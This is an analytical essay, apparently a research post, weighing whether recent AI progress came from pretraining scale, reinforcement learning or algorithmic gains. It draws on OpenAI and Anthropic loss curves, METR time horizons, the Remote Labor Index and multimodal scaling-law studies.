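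So the tokenizer might explain why the early stretch looks so flat, but not the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, this time to one that cuts code into more pieces.

The small test set matters less because all the models predicted the same files. An unusually difficult file raises every model's loss, so the differences between models are steadier than the losses themselves. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a series of successively lower losses.

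A narrow test set is a bigger problem than a small one. If OpenAI put more or better code into its training data in 2026, the loss on code would fall quickly while the loss on novels or news might hardly move. Ivanov estimated the rise in ability at a given loss among open-weight models and found it was similar whether the loss was measured on code, web text or miscellaneous training data. Code therefore seems a fair stand-in for text in general across those models, but their developers may not have changed their training data as OpenAI might have.

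### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures are a better check because they come from a second company. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be clearer at OpenAI partly because its loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

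Those earlier years matter most for the claim of a stall, because if the method itself had stopped working in 2024, Anthropic's loss should have flattened along with OpenAI's. Google's experience appears to have been closer to Anthropic's. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, said in November 2025 that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen, and credited both better pretraining and better post-training. Vinyals gave no loss figures and was promoting a new product, so his statement is weaker evidence than a loss curve.

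The two published curves can't share a vertical axis because they measure loss per token and the companies use different tokenizers. A change of tokenizer within one company causes the same problem. Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. Suppose both companies' models have a total loss of 700 nats on the same passage. If OpenAI's tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens and Anthropic's into 1,300, the loss per token is 0.70 for OpenAI and 0.54 for Anthropic. Anthropic would seem to be far beyond Pachocki's window, although the two models predict the passage equally well.

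Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy. But OpenAI and Anthropic also measured loss on different data, and no conversion corrects for that. Both companies would have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of training, which is harder once more than one company has a copy. Until then, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves, with some caution, but not their heights.

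### Catch-up or acceleration

If the 2026 drop is real, it has two main explanations. OpenAI may have been making up for lost time, or AI systems may have begun to speed up pretraining research.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case for a catch-up. Observers of the industry widely believe that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, came a model with the codename Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition. By then the company had also acquired far more computing power than its base models had used. Once the pretraining problems were solved, it could apply the accumulated improvements and the idle capacity in quick succession.

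The timing fits this account. gw guesses that GPT-6.2, or a model built on the same pretraining run, produced the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published in September. That would leave five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates put the length of a company's largest training runs at three to four months. gw calls this account the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming it is certain, and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, is compatible with it, crediting the model to years of research and big bets, including pretraining, but companies tend to write such things about every flagship model.

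The other explanation is that AI assistance caused the break. AI agents became much better at programming over the same period, and improving a training run involves a lot of programming. Mowshowitz sees the figures as a further reason to think that AI progress is accelerating and will keep accelerating. But the timing makes AI assistance a less likely cause of the initial break. A model released in early 2026 was pretrained some months earlier, using research done earlier still, when coding agents were weaker. Pachocki seems to expect the largest effect later. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

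A similar dispute over benchmark scores suggests caution, because a company's curve bends sharply when it is late to adopt something that works, even if the field as a whole is moving no faster. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), broke down the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. People now attribute Anthropic's speed-up to help from coding agents, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same single speed-up, and that Anthropic's came later.

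Catch-up better explains the break in OpenAI's trend, because it accounts for both the flat years and the steep one, and it fits Anthropic's steadier decline. Help from AI may still have sped up the recovery, and it could explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly again within the next year or so, as the backlog runs out. If AI research assistants are responsible, the steep decline should continue and become clearer at other companies.

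A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should show up in what models can do, but METR finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work something out, and improving at either raises benchmark scores. From 2024 to 2025 OpenAI improved mainly in the use of output tokens, so scores rose while loss barely changed. For example, Lorica says GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If more of the progress then came from pretraining in 2026, scores could have kept rising at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than its full reports.

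### What falling loss on code leaves open

By 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen well below its earlier level, and Anthropic's had kept falling in the meantime, so people who said in 2024 that pretraining had reached a permanent limit were wrong. The reports of disappointing runs may all have been accurate, but they aren't evidence of a limit to the method, because those runs either went badly or produced the modest gain that a tenfold increase in compute should bring.

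The figures don't settle milder doubts about scaling. The losses were published without the compute used to reach them, so they can't test the claim that each improvement takes more compute than the last, and Kaplan himself credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figures also cover less than a year of rapidly falling loss at one company, and they can't show how long the fall will last. Nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on code, so they can't show how close present models are to it either.

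The figures don't measure perception, because both companies tested only how well their models predict text, and OpenAI's text was all code. A model could pass through Pachocki's window by getting better at predicting variable names, function calls and the logic of large programs, without learning anything new about how a cup tips over.

A comparable record for perception would need the losses of successive models on a fixed set of held-out video or robot recordings. It would be harder to interpret than the record for code, because much of the loss on video comes from detail that no model can predict.

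## Whether recent gains came from scaling or from something else

OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2023 and 2025, while their pretraining loss barely changed. The clearest case is GPT-4o and o3, which were released less than a year apart and had almost equal losses, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 22-point gap is large, since Epoch AI's own scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

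The losses and index scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's December post. The last column gives METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 9 minutes |
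| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 91 minutes |

The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are close enough to suggest that the three grew out of the same base model or very similar ones. If so, the table comes close to isolating the effect of everything done after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

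Pretraining still helped. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, mostly because it was a bigger base model. That gain is nearly half of what o3 gained by other means.

### How practice on checkable tasks raises ability

Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the training works like this:

1. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to pass a set of tests.
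2. The model writes several attempts, say 16.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The program subtracts the average reward of the group from each attempt's reward. It then makes every token of the above-average attempts a little more likely and every token of the others a little less likely.

If two of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.125. Each success gets a weight of +0.875 and each failure −0.125, so training shifts the model toward whatever it did in the two successful attempts. No one has to label which steps were good. Over many problems, behaviors that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or starting again after a contradiction, become more common.

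These habits make answers longer, and the extra text is itself useful. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to state the product of 347 and 286 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within a few passes through its layers. If it first writes down the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, it can work them out one at a time and then add them to get 99,242. An answer of 20,000 tokens also uses about 100 times as much compute as one of 200. GPT-4o could already reason in writing when asked, but reinforcement learning made later models much better at using a long answer.

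Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. If a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. A better base model that solves it once in 20 attempts raises that to 56%. Lower pretraining loss can therefore allow reinforcement learning to work on harder problems, even if the lower loss adds little to the score by itself.

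### How fast ability has risen

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines joined at a break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

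The date is oddly early, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024. The method may partly explain this. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so the fit may have started the steeper line early to make up for a later jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump by fitting one line to reasoning models and a separate line to the rest. It then tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and predicting later ones. The pair of separate lines did best overall on three of the four measures. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

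In Epoch AI's more recent data, the highest score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The highest reasoning-model score was 162 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

METR's time horizons also rose quickly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate against the time experts need for each task, then finding where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The pace increased within that period, with horizons doubling about every four months between o1, which reached 39 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus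 4.5, which reached 289 minutes eleven months later.

Cotra guessed in January 2026 that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained too few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR later warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

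Some tenfold rises in time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About half of the doublings from GPT-4o to o3 fall below 30 minutes, where gains are easier, so the table's factor of ten exaggerates the difference between the two models.

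Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A claim that progress doubled or stalled therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact ratio of 15.5 to 8.3. The objection matters much less for the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, which needs only the order of the two models, and Epoch AI's public index puts them in the same order.

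METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the results show that some abilities are still growing exponentially and that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

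### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a harder test of whether these gains carry over to ordinary work. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

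Fable 5.2 is only two points ahead of Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's index, but it completes almost twice as many projects. One likely reason is that a single bad part can spoil a whole project. Suppose a project has 20 parts and all of them must be right:

| Success rate on each part | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| 83.2% | 2.5% |
| 92.5% | 21% |
| 95.7% | 41% |

On these invented but plausible assumptions, a fairly modest gain in reliability produced the enormous rise since 2025. The rise is still just as valuable, since clients pay for finished work. The same arithmetic makes it hard to forecast from the early scores, because an index can stay near zero for a long time and then climb very quickly.

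### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning is now a main source of progress, the next thing to know is what more of it will buy. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this and found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

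R is the share of test problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the rise is. If B is 1, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% at compute M, 56% at ten times M and 59.6% at a hundred times M. The last tenfold increase in compute adds less than four percentage points.

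Their formula could predict the result of a long training run from its early part, which gives reinforcement learning some of the predictability that made pretraining attractive to investors. Many details of the recipe changed only how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but others changed the ceiling itself. Using a bigger model or letting the model reason at greater length could also raise it. A run that flattens is a sign that a developer has exhausted one combination of model, problems and recipe, but it is little evidence of how well the next combination will do.

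Toby Ord is more pessimistic. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he argues that a model learns very little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the average attempt yields 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

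Some bits are worth much more than others, so counting them has the same weakness here as in LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model. Most of what a model learns from a page of web text concerns names, phrasing and trivia. Whether a program works is a single bit, but it concerns exactly the skill the developer wants. o1 and o3 gained a great deal from such bits. Ord's point is stronger as a warning about long tasks. If an agent works for a week before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, each bit of feedback takes a week of computing.

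He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, and that the improvement at a fixed answer length is too small to drive progress. Training a better base model is a one-time expense, but a model that needs 100 times as many tokens costs 100 times as much to run on every question, until cheaper chips and smaller models bring the price down.

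When Ord wrote, attempts to scale up pretraining seemed to have stalled, so he expected slower progress from compute. Progress hasn't slowed so far. The ECI record kept rising at about the same rate through the first half of 2026, and pretraining loss began to fall quickly. Because both stages were improving at once, we can't tell from the totals whether reinforcement learning alone was running into diminishing returns. Anthropic's figures allow a narrower comparison, between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August. Loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248 while the index score rose from 169.9 to 174.6, so something other than lower loss was still adding several points in two months.

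### More from the same compute

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less compute, through better network designs, data or training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the method behind the ECI, estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 would match a run of 3.6 × 10^27 operations using 2024 methods. The estimate measures ability by benchmark results, so it includes gains from reinforcement learning and better data as well as any improvement in pretraining.

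*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates that GPT-4o and its contemporaries were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, with comparable or better performance. Their developers improved them by ending pretraining with higher-quality data, using synthetic examples to teach them to follow instructions, and tuning them on human and AI feedback. These methods gave more improvement per dollar than building a bigger model.

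In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often considerably fewer. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

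Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, with a wide margin of error, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than about five times as much compute. It estimates 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI, while the Claude models in the index from February to July 2026 scored between 152 and 162, so it seems some of them did better with less than a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 had no marked lead even over its contemporaries. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports a suspicion that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

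Compute still matters. Developers find better methods by running experiments, many of them large, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than others, though it can't see their figures (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). But the link between the size of a single training run and the resulting model's ability has weakened, and simple forecasts from compute rely on that link.

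AI systems now do part of this research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely. If the estimate is roughly right, better methods should keep arriving quickly for a while, at least the kind that AI can find by running many experiments.

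### Why both sides claim the result

Sceptics of pure scaling can say they were right. Sutskever and Marcus had both doubted that bigger pretraining runs would be enough, and the biggest advance of the period, seen in o3, came from a different kind of training rather than simply from training a larger GPT-4 to predict more text.

Supporters of scaling answer that nothing essential changed and that developers merely moved compute from one stage of training to another. They note that o3 is still a Transformer that writes one token at a time, and that its new abilities depend on a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, and both it and longer reasoning give better results with more compute.

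Much of this disagreement is about what "scaling" means. If it means more parameters and more text, scaling explains less than half of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, since GPT-4.5 shows roughly how much a tenfold larger pretraining run helped. If it means putting more compute into general learning methods, as in Sutton's essay, the reasoning models are a success for scaling. The record is evidence against the narrower claim about parameters and text. It is also evidence against the view of some critics that each new obstacle will require a new architecture, because in this case a new way of training the existing architecture was enough.

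Recent gains were hard to forecast, whether they are attributed to scaling or to something else. Someone who extended the ECI trend in April 2024 at 8.3 points a year would have been about 12 points too low by the end of 2025. Tracking budgets and chips would not have revealed the change in advance, because it came from a method that suddenly began to work. But the wait for that method was short. OpenAI had the compute, a good base model and people looking for ways to use both, and Pachocki expects most discoveries to happen this way.

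### Code, mathematics and text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from work that a computer can check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem without outside tools, a kind of task that recent training has not emphasised. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores, too few to detect an acceleration reliably. Together with METR's findings on judgment, these results give some reason to think that the gains are largest on tasks similar to those the models practised.

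The Remote Labor Index is a partial exception, because people judge the results and many projects involve drawings, 3D objects or video. The steep rise in scores shows that progress extends beyond exam questions and unit tests. But an agent can build a 3D model through written commands, inspect it from several angles and correct it over many hours. The index therefore measures whether the finished files are good enough, without separately testing how well the agent saw them.

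Longer reasoning is also of limited use when a model must act quickly. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 100 seconds for a 10,000-token chain of thought. A robot can take that long to plan how to clear a table, but a glass that slips off the edge reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. That is enough time for perhaps 40 tokens, and the robot needs part of it to move its hand.

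## What adding images, sound and sensor data does

Sutskever expected models to learn things from images and video that they would learn slowly or not at all from text, and LeCun thinks most of what people know about the world comes through the senses. But a model has limited parameters and training, and learning from images uses some of both. Adding images could therefore make the model better or worse at everything else. In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured the effect by training families of small models under controlled conditions.

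### Early and late fusion

Most systems that can process images have used late fusion, in which developers add an image network to an already trained language model and continue training. In early fusion, a single Transformer learns from text and images from the start. Shukor and colleagues compared the two designs across 457 models with 300 million to 4 billion parameters. In the main runs, 45% of the data was captioned images, 45% was interleaved documents (web pages with the pictures left in place among the text), and 10% was plain text. Both designs started from random parameters, so neither benefited from earlier training.

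At equal compute, early-fusion and late-fusion models reached almost the same loss, which fell at the same rate as compute grew. Early fusion did slightly better in the smallest models, trained faster and needed less memory. After further training on questions about images, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion. At this scale, the separate image network used in late fusion brings no advantage.

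Late fusion is cheaper for a company that already has a trained language model, while early fusion may be cheaper for one that has to pay for all the training. In *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), a captioning model that started from random parameters needed over ten times as much data to reach the same loss as one built on a finished language model. Shukor and colleagues found a smaller gap when the training data also included documents and plain text. Their from-scratch model caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, though it might need up to a trillion to catch up on documents and text. The model it was compared with started from a language model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens.

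In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) kept the total amounts of text and captions fixed and varied only the timing of the captions. These are the results for a model with a billion parameters. HellaSwag tests everyday knowledge in text, and MME and GQA consist of questions about pictures.

| Captions begin | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
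| At the start | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| After three quarters of the text | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7% | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| After all the text | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4% | 68.4% | 42.1% |

When captions are introduced later, they make up a larger share of the remaining training, and the model predicts them better but forgets more of what it learned from text. The lower caption loss did not consistently raise scores on the picture tests. On a third test, about scanned documents, later captions helped the billion-parameter model but not one with 300 million. Liew and colleagues suggest that answering a question about a picture takes language as well as vision, so a loss in language ability can cancel a gain in vision. The advantage of late captions also shrinks as models grow. The gap in caption loss between the earliest and latest introduction was 0.159 nats in the smaller model and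 0.095 in the larger one. They therefore recommend early fusion for large models.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, recommend it too, partly on weaker evidence. They trained each model on a trillion tokens and delayed the images by up to 800 billion. Most vision scores fell steadily as the delay grew. But half of the tokens after the delay were visual, so the model with the longest delay was trained on 100 billion visual tokens, compared with 500 billion for the model with no delay. Having fewer images could explain much of the decline.

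Another of their experiments avoids this problem by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after text-only phases of different lengths. Models with longer text-only phases had less active image-processing layers and directed less attention to the image. Han and colleagues call this "vision laziness". A model that is good with text can often guess an answer from the wording of the question, so training does less to teach it to use the picture. This may help explain why some capable models make elementary visual mistakes, although layer activity is only an indirect measure of how well a model interprets images.

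### What a word is worth for learning about pictures

Liew and colleagues also measured exchange rates between kinds of data. An exchange rate is how much a token of one kind lowers the loss on another kind, compared with a token of that other kind.

| Loss to be lowered | Token used | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Plain text | 0.013 caption tokens |
| Interleaved documents | Plain text | 1.34 interleaved tokens |
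| Plain text | Captions | 0.44 text tokens |
| Plain text | Interleaved documents | 0.77 text tokens |

Suppose a model trains on 30 billion tokens of plain text and then on 10 billion tokens of captions. For predicting captions, its training is worth

10 billion + 0.013 × 30 billion = 10.4 billion caption tokens

so the text contributed almost nothing. On the constants for the 300-million-parameter model, it lowers the caption loss by less than 0.01 nats. If the second stage uses interleaved documents instead, the training is worth 10 + 1.34 × 30, or about 50 billion interleaved tokens, and the text lowers the loss on those documents by about 0.18 nats. Interleaved documents are mostly ordinary prose, which a model can learn from plain text. Captions are short labels whose wording depends on the picture.

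This counts against the idea that a model can learn most of what it needs for vision from text, at least if caption loss is the measure. The result depends heavily on that measure, because a model can get better at predicting interleaved documents without learning much from the pictures in them.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, asked what images cost a model's language ability. They trained early-fusion models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The loss on text and the loss on multimodal data each followed a power law in compute with a floor, as in text-only training. From these curves they estimated how much compute a model needs to match the text loss of a text-only model:

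| Multimodal tokens per text token | Compute spent on text | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 95.2 | 104.7 |
| 0.2 | 91.5 | 109.8 |
| 0.3 | 89.9 | 116.9 |

In the last row, the model uses 27 units on multimodal data and needs 10 fewer units on text, so each multimodal unit lowers the text loss as much as about 0.37 text units. In the other rows the figure is between 0.46 and 0.50. These values are close to the 0.44 that Liew and colleagues found for captions, although the two teams used different models and data. Part of the benefit probably comes from the words that accompany the pictures.

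An extra 17% is modest for a model that can also process images. When Wu and colleagues held the amount of text constant, the average score on 16 text benchmarks was about the same with and without the multimodal data. However, the multimodal models did better on two tests of spatial reasoning, even though the questions described their mazes and maps entirely in words. The difference was small for the smallest models and increased with model size. The multimodal models had 30% more training, but this didn't raise the average of their other scores, so the images are the most likely cause. This is some of the best evidence that training on images can teach a model something it then uses in text-only tasks.

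### How much data images and sound need

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), with LeCun as one of the senior authors, trained models that generate both text and images. The models predict text token by token. For images, they use diffusion to produce the kind of compressed representation that an existing image network computes, and a decoder turns that representation into pixels.

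The team found that as models grow, the amount of training data they need rises faster for images than for text. The best amount of data grew with compute budget C as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images, while the best model size grew as C^0.47 for text and C^0.37 for images. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would then require about 180 times as much text and 2,500 times as many image tokens. The ratio of images to text would have to rise 14-fold, or 51-fold at a trillion parameters. A developer could not train one model on the ideal amount of both.

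A mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, reduces this mismatch. With this design, the data exponents were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, and the ratio at 100 billion active parameters would have to rise about fivefold instead of 14-fold. Text benefits from many parameters, and the extra experts supply them without adding computation per token. The model learned during training to use more experts for text than for images, without a preset division.

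Other teams have not found that images need as much training data. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, using mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The table shows how much larger the model and its training data would be under each team's fit if compute rose 100-fold.

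| Team | Data | Model size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, without experts | Text | × 9 | × 11 |
| Tong and colleagues, without experts | Images | × 5.5 | × 18 |
| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion | Captioned images | × 11 | × 9 |
| Wu and colleagues, 0.3 mixture | Images with text | × 18 | × 6 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text | × 10 | × 10 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Images | × 10 | × 10 |
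| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio | × 17 | × 6 |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the models predict different things. Shukor's and Wu's models take images as input but don't generate them, Tong's generate them by diffusion, and Khandelwal's predict them as codes from a fixed vocabulary. The need for large amounts of data may therefore come from one way of generating images rather than from vision itself.

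The audio result is also unsettled. Khandelwal and colleagues found that extra compute helped more when used to add parameters than to train on more recordings. An earlier audio study, which used ordinary Transformers instead of mixtures of experts, found roughly the reverse.

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how text, images and audio affect one another in training. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens. Images interfere even more with learning audio, while audio has no clear effect on learning text or images. Sharing the network hurts audio learning the most. When audio makes up a tenth of the training tokens, the model learns it as though it had only 19% of its parameters. At the same share of tokens, the figure is 47% for images and 66% for text.

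### Repeating images and recordings

A developer who runs short of text can repeat it several times with little loss. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether this also works for images and audio, using the same kind of formula that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for text. Repeated images and audio lose their value faster than repeated text. The constant that sets how slowly this happens was 15.4 for text, 1.0 for images and 1.76 for audio. The table shows the value of each further pass as a share of the value of the same amount of new data.

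| Pass | Images | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 63% | 76% | 97% |
| Third | 23% | 43% | 91% |
| Fifth | 3% | 14% | 80% |

Repeating a set of images, however many times, never makes it worth more than a set of different images twice its size. For audio, the limit is 2.76 times. The contrast with text may be overstated, because mixtures of experts memorise repeated text faster than ordinary Transformers do. These limits would matter little for plain video, which is plentiful, but much more for carefully captioned images or recordings of rare sounds.

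Repetition can still be the best option when one kind of data is scarce. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a 120-billion-parameter model with a budget of 15 trillion tokens, where text, images and audio matter equally. Under their law, the best plan is to make 2.6 passes over a trillion image tokens and 5.3 passes over half a trillion audio tokens, while leaving over 5 trillion tokens of available text unused.

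### Why some experiments find help and others harm

Training on images appears to improve text performance in two of these studies and to harm it in another. According to Liew's and Wu's figures, 100 billion image-related tokens improve text performance as much as roughly 40 to 50 billion text tokens do, while according to Khandelwal's, they reduce it by about the same amount.

The design of the network explains part of the conflict. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which draws information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Han and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of text and deliberately simple images, and varied which of these steps the two shared. Compared with a text-only model, perplexity on text was 0.27 higher when text and images shared everything, 0.21 lower when they shared attention but had separate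 feed-forward steps, and about the same when they shared nothing.

Their explanation is that shared attention lets each kind of data influence how the model processes the other, while separate feed-forward steps stop the two from competing for the same parameters. Tong's models keep those steps separate or develop specialised experts, and they show little interference. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for specialised experts in their own models and found none, which fits the stronger interference in those models.

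It also matters whether a model has to produce images or only interpret them. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two tasks separately, text helped the model describe pictures but interfered with generating them. Wu's models don't generate images.

Captions can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Tong and colleagues trained each model on 520 billion text tokens, and gave the multimodal models another 520 billion tokens of other data. Models trained with silent, unlabelled video predicted web text slightly better than the text-only model, while those trained with captioned images did worse than it. Captions are written differently from ordinary prose, and the team attributes most of the decline to that difference.

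Small improvements in text loss are weak evidence that a model has learned about the world from pictures. In a comparison by Han and colleagues, pictures of a single colour improved text perplexity by 0.21, while video made it 0.05 worse and natural photographs 0.08 worse. Single-colour pictures contain no information about objects or motion, so the gain must have another source, perhaps an effect on how training proceeds.

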